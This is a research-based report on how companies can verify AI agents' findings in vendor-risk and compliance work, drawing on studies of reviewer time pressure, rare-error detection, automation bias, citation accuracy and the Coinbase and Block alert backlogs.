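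Cutting the time for each case seems to do more damage. In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2014) followed individual US examiners through 1.4 million applications. Each promotion cut an examiner's hours per application by 10 to 15%. For applications about artificial intelligence, the time allotted fell from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade in the comparison to 23.4 hours at the highest. Between those grades, the share of applications that examiners granted rose by 9 to 19 percentage points.

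Supervisors assign most applications at random within a technical field, so senior and junior examiners get inventions of similar quality. Senior examiners also work with less supervision, but some promotions cut the hours allowed per application without changing the supervision, which helped Frakes and Wasserman separate the two effects. Their evidence that the additional patents were invalid is indirect. Owners renewed these patents less often, and other patents cited them less.

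US law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who runs out of time before finding grounds for refusal must grant it. Hurried examiners made fewer rejections for obviousness, which take especially long because the examiner has to combine several earlier documents. A review tool has the same default if its findings take effect unless somebody objects. Its hurried users may well stop comparing documents before they stop checking single facts.

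At the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), staff read companies' annual reports and send comment letters about problems. *How Busyness Influences SEC Compliance Activities* (Gunny and Hermis, 2019) covers 26,620 company-years, of which 71% ended in December, so most of the reports arrived together. Staff were about 1.6% less likely to send a letter to companies with a December year-end, and took longer when they did. The letters these companies received were more likely to concern revenue or to lead to a correction of the accounts.

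Gunny and Hermis looked for missed problems by examining later corrections that the SEC had not prompted. These were not significantly more common for filings from the busy season. This is weaker evidence than the patent study because the test covers only errors that somebody eventually found, and because companies that end their year in December may differ in other ways.

The difference between the two results still makes sense, because the SEC's reviewers have no deadline for sending a letter and can let work wait while they start with the most serious cases, whereas patent examiners have a fixed allowance of hours for each application. Auditors also have outside deadlines, and earlier research that Gunny and Hermis cite found that audit quality falls when auditors are busy. These findings support Naito's preference for letting a visible queue build up rather than letting quality drop unnoticed.

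### Why rare errors are easy to miss

Even a rested reviewer with enough time may miss errors when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated this in the laboratory with an artificial baggage check. People missed four times as large a share of the targets when targets appeared in 1% of images as when they appeared in 50%, according to Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

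Very rare targets are even harder to find. In a phone game about airport screening, players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The underlying study, *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, used millions of trials. Players had nothing at stake, but Chen and Howe note that trained radiologists and security officers also miss more targets when targets are rare.

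People who rarely find anything tend to stop searching sooner and to want stronger evidence before they report a target. Their attention also drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Ibanez and Toffel found something similar among food inspectors. Inspectors recorded 1.51% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation at the previous one, so a run of clean visits would make them less strict.

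A reviewer whose agents are nearly always right is in much the same position. Suppose reviewers spend 20 minutes on each of 1,000 findings, or 333 hours in total. In this invented comparison, they catch 90% of errors when errors are common and 60% when they are rare:

| | Agent wrong 20% of the time | Agent wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong findings | 200 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 180 | 6 |
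| Missed errors | 20 | 4 |
| Review hours per error caught | 1.9 | 56 |

The better agent still results in fewer missed errors, so the rarity effect is not a reason to keep a bad one. But reviewing everything the better agent produces takes almost 30 times as much work per error caught.

Choosing outputs by risk should help reviewers notice errors as well as save time, because errors are more common among the outputs they see. In the supplier example with five risk groups, 28.5% of the 200 findings that reviewers saw were wrong, compared with 7.3% of all findings. Only 2% of the other 800 were wrong, so people who check a sample of those are likely to miss a larger share of the errors in it. The company will then underestimate how often its unreviewed findings are wrong.

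### Automation bias in experiments with AI

Participants in most of these search tasks received no suggested answer, but reviewers of agents' work see a recommendation before they decide. Several experiments have tested what happens when that recommendation is wrong.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the right grade about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose the right grade only 20% of the time, and even the most experienced only 46%.

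Training in the use of AI apparently does not stop people from following bad AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had taken such training. One group received chatbot advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases and scored about 73%. The other group received sound advice in every case and scored about 85%. Neither group worked without advice, so the trial does not show whether bad advice made the physicians do worse than they would have alone.

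In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labeling task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged put in less effort and accepted more wrong suggestions. A company could reduce this effect by letting reviewers send a faulty finding back to the agent with a short note. Beck and colleagues also found that people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

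Professionals can also trust AI too little. Commerford and colleagues (2022), in *Man Versus Machine*, gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's accounting estimate. Auditors told that the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those told it came from a human specialist. A vendor-risk reviewer with the same distrust might dismiss an agent's warning about a supplier because the supplier's own account sounds plausible.

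*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. Combinations tended to outperform both when the people were more accurate than the AI. Most of the experiments used systems far weaker than today's agents, so that condition is now harder to meet. Reviewers probably add most where they have information the agent lacks, such as what the business really plans to do with a supplier.

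None of these experiments had compliance staff review a supplier file prepared by an AI agent. They show that automation bias can be large among professionals, but not how large it would be in that job.

### Planting known errors

Companies can counter the rarity effect by planting known errors among the outputs. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this with students who searched for a letter T among L shapes. A target appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays. They mixed 50 displays with a known target into every 250 ordinary ones and told the students after each planted target whether they had found it. The students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. In a later experiment with 32 students, the share they found rose from 68.0% to 75.6%.

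The planted targets have to resemble the real ones. In another experiment, 67 students looked for two kinds of target, but the researchers planted only one kind. The students got no better at finding the other kind. Eye tracking suggested this was because they looked first at shapes that resembled the targets planted most often, rather than inspecting more of each display. A company that planted only missing certificates would probably teach its reviewers to look for missing certificates. It should also plant outdated audit reports, importance tiers that are too low and citations that don't support the claim.

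The experiments increased the number of displays by between a fifth and a third. For a team that spends 100 hours a month on 300 findings, the same increase would add 20 to 33 hours. Someone also has to write believable errors and make sure none of them takes effect.

Chen and Howe tested whether planted targets are a better use of time than a second reader. In Australian breast screening, two radiologists read each image independently and a third settles disagreements. Chen and Howe imitated this with volunteers and artificial images, and compared it with having one person read each image and spend the time saved on images with planted targets. The planted targets raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%.

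Readers seemed to find more targets this way, but they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that readers became better at telling targets from harmless shapes. In each experiment, only 13 volunteers did the first reading under both methods, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected. The method also took more time than its designers intended. In the first experiment, readers averaged 22.8 seconds before declaring an image clear, compared with 13.5 seconds under double reading. In vendor-risk work, more false alarms would mean more pointless questions to suppliers.

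Planted errors are more clearly useful for measuring how much reviewers miss. Becker and colleagues report that many countries require airports to project fake weapons into X-ray images of passengers' bags. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to attend further training.

A random sample of ordinary work contains too few errors to measure how often reviewers catch them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of a sample with two defects, where missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. A company can plant errors instead. If reviewers catch 28 of 40 planted errors, their true detection rate for such errors probably lies between about 55% and 82%. Reviewing those 40 takes about 13 hours at 20 minutes each. Planting errors also makes reviewers more alert, so the measured rate will be too high if the company later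 stops planting them.

### Recording a judgment before seeing the agent's

A reviewer who writes down an answer before seeing the agent's can't simply adopt the agent's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and other ways of making people think before they accept advice. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these methods than when they were shown an explanation. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best, so a company should expect complaints.

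People may also become too attached to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with the AI less often, whether the AI was right or wrong.

Judging a whole supplier file unaided would take as long as doing the assessment without an agent, which took most teams in the ProcessUnity survey more than 40 hours. But a reviewer might need only five minutes to choose a supplier's importance tier from the intake form before seeing the agent's choice, or 25 hours for 300 suppliers. This would be worthwhile because so much depends on the tier.

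### Second readers

Two reviewers tend to overlook the same things, so a second review catches fewer errors than it would if their misses were independent. If each independently missed 30% of errors, only 9% would get past both. Chen and Howe cite an experiment in which a second searcher usually missed the targets that the first had missed, and Becker and colleagues describe the results of later tests as mixed. Two reviewers who start from the same agent's draft probably miss even more of the same errors. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original documents, although that takes longer.

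Frequent agreement between graders is weak evidence that they are right. In one of Jarmak's examples, two graders each pass 90 of 100 outputs and reject ten, with five rejections in common. They agree on 90% of the outputs, but chance alone would produce 82% agreement because each grader passes nearly everything.

Having a second person read every finding would raise the example team's 100 hours to 200, not counting time spent settling disagreements. A company can save much of that extra time by using second readers only for risky cases. The best evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two methods (Hernström et al., 2025). In the standard group, two radiologists read each woman's images. In the other group, an AI system scored the images, and only those with high scores were read twice. Radiologists in that group could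 also see the system's marks.

The AI-supported group needed 44% fewer readings, and radiologists found 29% more cancers without a significant increase in false alarms. This is much stronger evidence that AI can reduce review work and improve the result than any of the laboratory experiments provides. Because at least one radiologist still read every woman's images, the trial supports cutting the second review of low-risk cases but not leaving them without any human review.

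### Shorter days, forced delays and rewards

Spreading work more evenly takes no additional reviewer time. If Ibanez and Toffel's estimate holds, an inspector who makes three visits on each of two days will find about 2% more violations than one who makes five visits on the first day and one on the second, which is a small gain. Ibanez and Toffel report in *Online Supplement to How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* that inspectors considered limits on daily visits feasible, often at no added cost.

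The published version of their study, *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, gives a larger figure. Inspectors would detect 11% more violations if the daily schedule effects disappeared and the increase in strictness after a bad inspection also doubled, so a company can't expect that much from shorter days alone.

Software that stopped reviewers from accepting a finding until, say, two minutes had passed would probably achieve little. Chen and Howe report that forcing people to search for longer did not reduce misses in difficult searches. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people were shown which parts of an image they had not yet looked at, but still missed as many rare targets as before. The patent study is consistent with these findings because a larger allowance gives examiners time they can use, whereas a forced delay only makes people wait.

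Feedback may matter less than it seems. In Becker and colleagues' final experiment, planted targets appeared to help because people came to expect more targets, not because of the feedback alone. Rewards look somewhat more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when they were equal. Rarity still affected performance more than reward did. A company that offered reviewers such rewards would have to penalize false alarms, or reviewers would have a reason to reject good findings.

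### From images and inspections to supplier files

Someone searching an image has to decide when to stop looking. A reviewer with a list of the agent's claims can work through it to the end, so the rarity effect may be weaker there, although the reviewer can still accept claims without really reading the cited passages. The effect could be just as strong when the reviewer looks for something the agent left out, because the reviewer must then decide when to stop searching hundreds of pages.

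Patent examination resembles vendor-risk work more than image search does, because examiners read long documents and compare them with a standard. But the examiners in the study looked for the evidence themselves and had no agent's draft to accept or reject, so their results are probably better evidence about the effects of lack of time than about automation bias.

The direction of these effects is therefore more likely to carry over to supplier files than their size. A company could measure the size on its own staff by planting one error in each of 100 files and randomly assigning half the files to the start of the day and half to the end. At 20 minutes per file, the review would take 33 hours. This test would reliably detect only a difference of about 25 percentage points or more, far larger than the decline Ibanez and Toffel found. Most companies would therefore need to pool results over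 many months.

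## Studies of how much evidence a reviewer is given

The passages that an agent attaches to its findings lengthen verification time, and therefore the queue, even if each one is short.

Suppose a supplier file contains 40 answers and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each attached passage:

| Passages per answer | Passages per file | Reading time per file | Files per reviewer in eight hours |
|---|---|---|---|
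| 8 | 320 | 107 minutes | 4.5 |
| 2 | 80 | 27 minutes | 18 |

These figures cover only reading. If the reviewer also needs a minute to decide on each answer, a file takes 147 minutes with all the passages and 67 minutes with a quarter of them. Removing three-quarters of the passages then raises daily output from 3.3 files to 7.2, which is much less than a fourfold increase. Twenty seconds per passage is also enough only for a short excerpt. If the reviewer has to open a document and read around the passage, the three minutes used in the earlier examples are more realistic.

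### What a shorter list leaves out

Suppose the payroll provider answers that it tests its recovery plan every year. The two highest-ranked passages, from its own policy and last year's questionnaire, both support the answer. The fifth-ranked passage comes from its SOC 2 report, where the auditor notes that no test took place. A reviewer who sees only the top two passages will probably accept the answer.

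Precision and recall describe this trade-off. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are relevant, and recall is the share of all relevant passages that are retrieved. If the supplier's documents contain four relevant passages and the agent retrieves three of them plus five irrelevant ones, precision is 38% (3 of 8) and recall is 75% (3 of 4). Keeping only two relevant passages raises precision to 100% but cuts recall to 50%. A reviewer who reads only the attached passages can judge precision but not recall.

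If a reviewer's time costs €60 an hour, cutting the list of passages from eight to two saves €80 of reading per file. Suppose each file has one wrong answer, which costs €200 if missed, and the reviewer always notices a contradicting passage if it is on the list. The cut then saves money only if it removes the contradicting passage in fewer than 40% of files. If a missed error costs €20,000, that limit falls to 0.4%.

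The deciding evidence often lies outside the item a reviewer would check first. In *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings*, Goldberg and Engelberg (2026) studied 9,967 warnings that two commercial security tools had rated as high severity. An agent from Sola Security, the security company where both authors work, investigated each warning and changed about three-quarters of the ratings, mostly downward. About half of the decisive evidence concerned something other than the flagged item. For example, a firewall rule that admits traffic from any address is less dangerous if everything behind it is reachable only from inside the network.

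Checks of the live systems confirmed the deciding fact in 99.4% of the cases they could settle. This suggests that an agent that attached evidence only about the flagged item would often leave out what mattered, though it doesn't prove that the new ratings were right.

### How many passages an agent should read

Giving an agent more passages doesn't reliably improve its answers. *mRAG* (2025) tested a model on questions about images. Giving the model five documents instead of one raised the chance that the right one was included from 66% to 81%, but the answers got slightly worse, apparently because the model gave too much weight to the first documents or because the irrelevant ones led to errors.

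The best number of documents depends partly on the quality of the search. *A Unified Model and Document Representation for On-Device Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a strong search method worked best with one or two documents, while results from a much weaker one kept improving up to five. If the right passage usually comes first, the others mostly add irrelevant text.

How much evidence is best also depends on the question. On questions that combine several facts, *Erase to Improve* (2025) got its worst results with one document and generally its best with three. In *ProRAG* (2026), one document was usually enough for simple factual questions, and using five did no harm. Similarly, a reviewer may need only one passage to check whether a supplier encrypts its backups, but several to judge whether its recovery plan is adequate.

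Results with longer lists also differ:

- In *MAVIS* (2025), sources supported the answers best when the model had 15 documents, with an 8.4% gain over five.
- In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025), accuracy leveled off at ten passages and then fell on two sets of questions, because the model began to return blank answers.
- In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025), adding 16 passages lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 71.1% to 70.5% and Llama-3.1's from 49.4% to 45.8%. The models sometimes left out necessary statements that a retrieved passage supported.

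Most of these models are far weaker than today's best, and none of the tests used supplier files, so a company can't apply the numbers directly to its own reviews. The reviewer doesn't need to see every passage the agent reads. An agent could read 15 passages and show the reviewer two, plus any that contradict the answer.

A second model can select the passages. In *ReAG* (2025), such a filter reduced the average number of passages per question from about 129 to six, which would cut a person's reading time from 43 minutes to two. However, the researchers measured the effect on a model's answers, not on people, and a stricter filter also discards more of the relevant passages.

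### Whether citations support the claims

A short list of passages helps only if the passages support what the agent claims. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions that required web searches. For the 11 leading commercial models, at least 94% of the cited links worked and more than 80% of the pages were on the right topic, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the claim, depending on the model. At those rates, 18 to 49 of the 80 citations in the shorter supplier file would fail to support their claims, though most would look fine at a glance.

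When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool uses from two to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers suggest that the models mixed up facts as the number of sources grew.

The test may have been too strict. A language model did the grading and counted uncertain cases as unsupported. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in a passage, including some the source may not have been meant to support. Other tests give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%, and another in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. Onweller and colleagues didn't test private document stores, so a company has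 to test its own agent on them.

An evaluation of the evidence given to a reviewer should also measure omissions. *DeepTRACE* (2025) separates citation accuracy, the share of citations that support their statements, from citation thoroughness, the share of all possible supporting citations that the answer includes. These are precision and recall applied to citations. In its worked example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so accuracy is 57%. The sources offered ten possible supporting citations, and the answer included four of them, so thoroughness is 40%.

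### Whether people open the sources

AI products often cite more sources than anyone is likely to read. *Sources of Truth* (2026) tested three of them with questions about mental health and found a median of 10 to 12 citations per answer in English. At that rate, forty answers would come with at least 400 citations.

Most people open very few of the references in AI answers. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references, whichever system they used. With ChatGPT, whose references they checked most, they clicked on about 12%. Their satisfaction ratings were still mostly above four out of five. Among ordinary web users, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026)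 found that 1% of visits to pages with an AI summary led to a click on a source cited in it.

Citations can increase trust without anyone checking them. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people who checked citations tended to trust the answers less. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answers no more than answers with no citations. This doesn't prove that checking lowered trust, since people may have checked the answers they already doubted.

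Compliance reviewers are paid to check, so they probably open more sources than students or web users do. A company can find out by recording which passages its reviewers open, though this won't show whether they understood them. If someone approves the file with 320 passages in half an hour, they had an average of less than six seconds for each.

### How irrelevant evidence weakens judgments

Additional passages can also make a reviewer's judgment worse. Hackenbrack (1992), in *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, asked auditors how much a client's risk of fraudulent reporting had changed. Their judgments were less extreme when the relevant evidence was mixed with facts that had no bearing on fraud, a pattern psychologists call the dilution effect.

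Later experiments tested what might reduce the dilution effect. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017) review several of them in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*. Two found that making auditors accountable for their judgments didn't help. One of these also found that time pressure reduced the effect, perhaps because hurried people ignore the less useful facts. But Favere-Marchesi and Pincus, in *The impact of accountability on the processing of nondiagnostic evidence*, found that accountability influenced the effect among internal auditors. Experience seems to help, since audit managers and partners were less susceptible than less senior auditors in Shelton's *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*.

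Eilifsen and colleagues gave auditors and auditing students three facts that pointed to fraud, followed by three that were irrelevant to it. When the irrelevant facts were favorable to the client, participants who gave probabilities lowered their estimate of fraud by an average of 25 percentage points, while those who worked with frequencies, such as the number of companies out of 1,000, lowered it by eight. The main analysis used 108 of the 174 complete responses and excluded most of the others because those participants had misjudged which facts were relevant. With a stricter selection of 63 responses, the overall difference between the two formats was no longer statistically significant on the same measure.

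One explanation for dilution is that people assume they are given information for a reason. Eilifsen and colleagues doubt that this explanation applies to audit evidence, but it could well apply to passages that an agent has selected as support.

Adding evidence can make a reviewer's judgment less harsh, even when the evidence is relevant. Lambert and Peytcheva (2020), in *When Is the Averaging Effect Present in Auditor Judgments?*, gave experienced auditors either one strong piece of unfavorable evidence or that piece plus a weaker unfavorable one. The auditors judged the client more harshly when they saw only the strong piece, and seemed to average the evidence rather than add it up. In a supplier file, a failed recovery test could therefore seem less serious if the agent lists it with three minor complaints about paperwork.

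### When software tests every transaction

Auditors had too much evidence to review long before AI agents existed. They traditionally checked a sample of transactions, but software can test all of them and flag the unusual ones, known as exceptions. *Addressing the Exception Prioritization Problem in Continuous Auditing Systems With Thresholding* (Svanberg, Öhman and colleagues, 2025) describes pilot projects that produced far more exceptions than auditors could follow up. Some organizations went back to sampling or switched the software off.

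Ranking exceptions can help reviewers find many of the errors without following up every exception. Svanberg and colleagues describe a US county's search for duplicate payments in which auditors found between 57% and 75% of the errors by following up only 15% of the exceptions. They prefer a ranking in which software uses past corrections to estimate the probability that each exception is an error, but they recommend training it on at least 1,000 known errors. A vendor-risk team that does a few hundred assessments a year would need a long time to collect that many. Combining transactions into totals reduces the number of exceptions but can hide errors in individual transactions.

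*Addressing Exceptions in the use of Audit Data Analytics* (2023), non-binding guidance from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council, discusses when auditors may change a tool's settings so that it flags fewer exceptions. In its example, a tool flags every sale that doesn't match a cash payment or a customer's debt. Many of the flagged sales are ordinary gift-card purchases, so the auditor can reasonably add gift cards to the expected patterns and run the tool again. According to the guidance, changing the settings just to reduce the work is generally not acceptable, and an auditor who lacks time should change the audit plan instead.

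The same distinction would work for agents. If an agent flags 200 suppliers because it doesn't recognize a valid type of certificate, the company should correct the rule. If the certificates really are missing, hiding the flags would conceal the problem without fixing it.

### Money-laundering triage with cited evidence

Torres and colleagues, whose alert system appeared earlier, tested whether cited evidence improves decisions about money-laundering alerts. Their main dataset contained 20,000 synthetic alerts and more than 16 million transactions, generated by a statistical model fitted to data from the bank Spar Nord. They trained the systems on earlier alerts and tested them on later ones. The last column below follows from the two before it:

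| Method | Suspicious alerts caught | Escalations that were suspicious | Escalations per 100 suspicious alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rules | 78% | 18% | 433 |
| Model using summary figures | 66% | 42% | 157 |
| Model using the network of transactions | 71% | 46% | 154 |
| Language model alone | 60% | 31% | 194 |
| Language model with retrieval | 73% | 49% | 149 |
| Full system | 75% | 53% | 142 |

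Replacing the simple rules with a conventional model achieved nearly all of the reduction in escalations. The full system reduced them slightly further and also gave the investigator reasons with citations.

The full system adds counterfactual checks to retrieval. These checks change a fact or remove a piece of evidence and run the analysis again. Suppose the system recommends escalation and cites nine cash deposits just under $10,000 as the reason. If the recommendation and its explanation stay the same after those deposits are removed, the explanation was probably not the real reason. The system responded appropriately to the removal of key evidence 57% of the time with retrieval alone and 76% of the time with the counterfactual checks added. In the remaining cases, an investigator could carefully check the cited evidence and still not learn what the recommendation depended on.

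The rate of inconsistent amounts, dates and similar details fell from 11% for the language model alone to 6% with retrieval and 3% with the full system. The rate of invented policy claims fell from 14% to 5% and then 2%. Fewer such errors should mean less correction work for investigators, but Torres and colleagues didn't measure anyone's time. They defined a measure of workload and planned to count the evidence items cited per alert, but reported no results for either.

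This gap is common. Gabani (2026), in *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows*, reviewed 18 sources on fraud and investigation. None gave a clear figure for the time or money spent per decision, and only three included evidence from people who use the systems.

### Ways to shorten checking

The studies above don't provide measured time savings for compliance reviewers, so the minutes below are estimates based on the 40-answer file.

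**The exact passage should appear beside each claim.** There is clear interest in this design but no clear evidence of its effect. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) used interviews to explore designs in which clicking a citation opens an excerpt from the source. In *Leveraging Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Risk Assessment* (Gültekin, Lilja and colleagues, 2025), 12 safety and security experts tried an AI assistant, and participants stressed the need for a clear chain of evidence. If finding a passage in its document takes 30 seconds, showing it directly would save 40 minutes on a file with 80 passages. However, an excerpt can leave out an important limit, such as "except those held by subcontractors" after "We encrypt all backups", so the reviewer should also see the surrounding paragraph.

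**An agent can show the reviewer only what changed since the last assessment.** Goldberg and Engelberg's agent reuses its earlier result if the information behind a finding hasn't changed, but they don't report how much work this saves. If ten of the 40 answers changed, reading eight passages for each would take 27 minutes, instead of 107 for all 40. But a mistake accepted last year could become permanent, or the supplier may have copied an old answer that is no longer true. Rechecking a random three of the 30 unchanged answers would add only eight minutes.

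**A system could show contrary evidence first.** Torres and colleagues' system lists contradicting or missing evidence separately from supporting evidence, but they didn't test the effect of the list by itself. A reviewer who sees the failed recovery test first could reject the answer without reading the other seven passages, which would save more than two minutes. The experiments on dilution also suggest that strong evidence has more influence when it stands alone. But the list may be empty only because the agent failed to recognize a contradiction, and a reviewer could wrongly conclude that there was none.

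**Marking missing evidence.** Goldberg and Engelberg's agent doesn't treat an empty search result as evidence of safety, since the data may never have been collected. Clearly marking evidence as "not found" would spare the reviewer a search, though their study didn't measure this effect. Using a fixed checklist of required documents is safer than letting the agent decide what is required, but the agent can still count an outdated audit report as present.

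Merging duplicates can shorten a review. In Goldberg and Engelberg's study, nearly identical items in the same situation shared one verdict. If a quarter of the 320 passages in the longer file were repeats, merging them would save 27 minutes. But similar certificates may cover different sites or years, and repetition can itself be a warning sign, as with the near-identical audit reports in the Delve allegations. Software should therefore record what it merges.

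Reviewers can reuse questionnaires and audit reports, because many suppliers run on the same few cloud services. If reading one cloud provider's SOC 2 report takes two hours and 30 suppliers depend on that provider, sharing one assessment could save 58 hours. However, any mistake in the shared assessment would be copied into all 30 files, and the report may not cover the services a particular supplier uses.

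People may also question work less when they didn't help produce it. AlphaGalileo's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* reports that auditors were less likely to follow up warning signs from data tests they hadn't helped develop. The study's abstract, published by North Carolina State University (2025), suggests that auditors feel less ownership of such tests. A company that reuses an assessment should therefore give it an expiry date and have each supplier's reviewer confirm that it covers the right service.

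## Backlogs documented in enforcement orders

New York's financial regulator has described two companies whose monitoring software raised alerts faster than people could review them. The cases show how long alerts waited and how reviewers worked once the backlog became an emergency. Both predate AI agents. The software flagged transactions but did not investigate them or propose decisions, so the cases provide no evidence about automation bias.

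### Coinbase

Coinbase runs a cryptocurrency trading platform with more than 100 million users. In January 2023, it agreed to pay a $50 million penalty and spend another $50 million on compliance (Fortune, 2023). The case is described in the New York State Department of Financial Services' *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc*, a consent order, which the regulator and the company agreed to without a trial.

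Monthly transactions grew 25-fold between January 2020 and November 2021, equivalent to doubling every 4.7 months. A company that doubled its review staff every year would have had only 3.6 times as many reviewers by then. If alerts had grown in step with transactions, each reviewer would have faced seven times as many alerts as in January 2020.

By the end of 2021, Coinbase had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts, many of them months old. At least 14,000 customers were also waiting for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks that high-risk customers require. The New York State Department of Financial Services said much of the alert backlog arose because Coinbase had too few compliance staff and could not predict or manage the growth in alerts. Coinbase also used an inadequate case management system until November 2021. Growth can't be the whole explanation, because the regulator had already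 found serious deficiencies in an examination covering mid-2018 to the end of 2019.

Coinbase told the regulator that it could clear the alerts by the end of February 2022, and hired more than 1,000 contractors to do it. By March, its own quality checks had revealed serious problems with some of the contractors' work. Coinbase reported in April that the backlog was gone, but did not tell the regulator about the problems until July.

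Three contractors, apparently firms, had cleared about 73,000 alerts. Coinbase hired an audit firm to check samples of their work, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed. For one contractor, 96% of 186 sampled alerts of one kind failed, and Coinbase decided to review all of that contractor's roughly 11,000 alerts again. Another contractor's failure rate for one kind of alert was 73%, which led to a second review of about 41,000 alerts. The two second reviews covered 71% of the alerts the three contractors had cleared.

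The failure rates probably overstate how badly the whole workforce did, because the audit firm examined only contractors that Coinbase already had doubts about. The order also doesn't define a failed check, so some failures may have been poorly documented decisions rather than dismissed suspicious transactions.

The regulator attributes the poor work mostly to inadequate preparation. Coinbase's training was not suited to so many people, and it did not properly track who attended. Some contractor firms did not carry out quality control to Coinbase's standards, and at first Coinbase had no system for auditing that control. Having few alerts per person may have made the work worse. If 1,000 people share 100,000 alerts equally, each gets only 100, so many will finish before they are good at the job.

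As in Bartolucci and Vivo's rework formula, hurried reviews can take more time in total than careful ones. If a proper review takes 30 minutes and a hurried one takes ten, but the company later has to redo 71% of the hurried reviews properly, the average is 10 + 0.71 × 30, or just over 31 minutes per alert. That excludes the time spent finding out which reviews were bad.

The number of waiting alerts was a poor measure of progress because it fell to zero while much of the checking still had to be done. A company with a backlog of agents' findings could avoid this by counting a finding as cleared only after a sample of its reviewer's work has passed a quality check. The company should take the first samples within days, before a new reviewer has gone through thousands of findings.

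The delays also allowed suspicious activity to continue. Despite the 30-day reporting deadline, Coinbase filed some reports more than six months after it first knew of the activity. In the backlogged alerts, the regulator found signs of possible money laundering, drug trafficking and activity linked to child sexual abuse material.

Coinbase's checks on customers had been superficial too. When its analysts did carry out enhanced due diligence, they often requested the minimum of documents and gave them only a cursory review. They sometimes accepted answers that did not address the question. Until December 2020, Coinbase often failed to give individual customers an informed risk rating. Without sound ratings, it could not give risky accounts the extra scrutiny its program called for. A vendor-risk program has the same weakness if its importance tiers are unreliable.

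In spring 2021, a fraudster opened a Coinbase account in a corporation's name without providing the identification Coinbase's policy required, then used an online form to request a daily withdrawal limit 50 times higher. Coinbase granted the request although the account had no activity, and more than $150 million passed through it in one day. Coinbase learned of this six days later from the corporation's bank, and the authorities eventually recovered the money. The order doesn't specify whether a person or a program approved the higher limit. Either could have refused the request after checking whether the customer had ever come near the old limit.

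### Block

In April 2025 New York fined Block, the owner of the payment service Cash App, $40 million (Claims Journal, 2025). Three months earlier, 48 state agencies had taken joint action against Block for violating anti-money-laundering laws, according to the Washington State Department of Financial Institutions' *Regulators take coordinated action in response to violations of Bank Secrecy Act* (2025).

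Block's backlog grew from about 18,000 alerts in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *In the Matter of Block, Inc.* Like Coinbase, Block had not predicted how its growing customer base would affect the number of alerts and the staff it needed. It had also introduced new monitoring tools, which generated more alerts.

That second cause most closely resembles what happens when a company adds AI agents. The new tools may well have been better at finding suspicious payments, but an alert is of little use until someone investigates it. A company can estimate the additional load before it switches on such a tool by running it on last month's data, counting the new alerts and multiplying that number by the time it takes to verify each one.

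Block's backlog grew by about 151,000 alerts in roughly two years, or about 300 per working day. If an analyst can review 20 alerts a day, 15 more analysts would have stopped the growth. At that rate, reviewing the same alerts later takes just as much work, about 30 person-years, so Block saved labor by waiting only if it never reviewed some of them.

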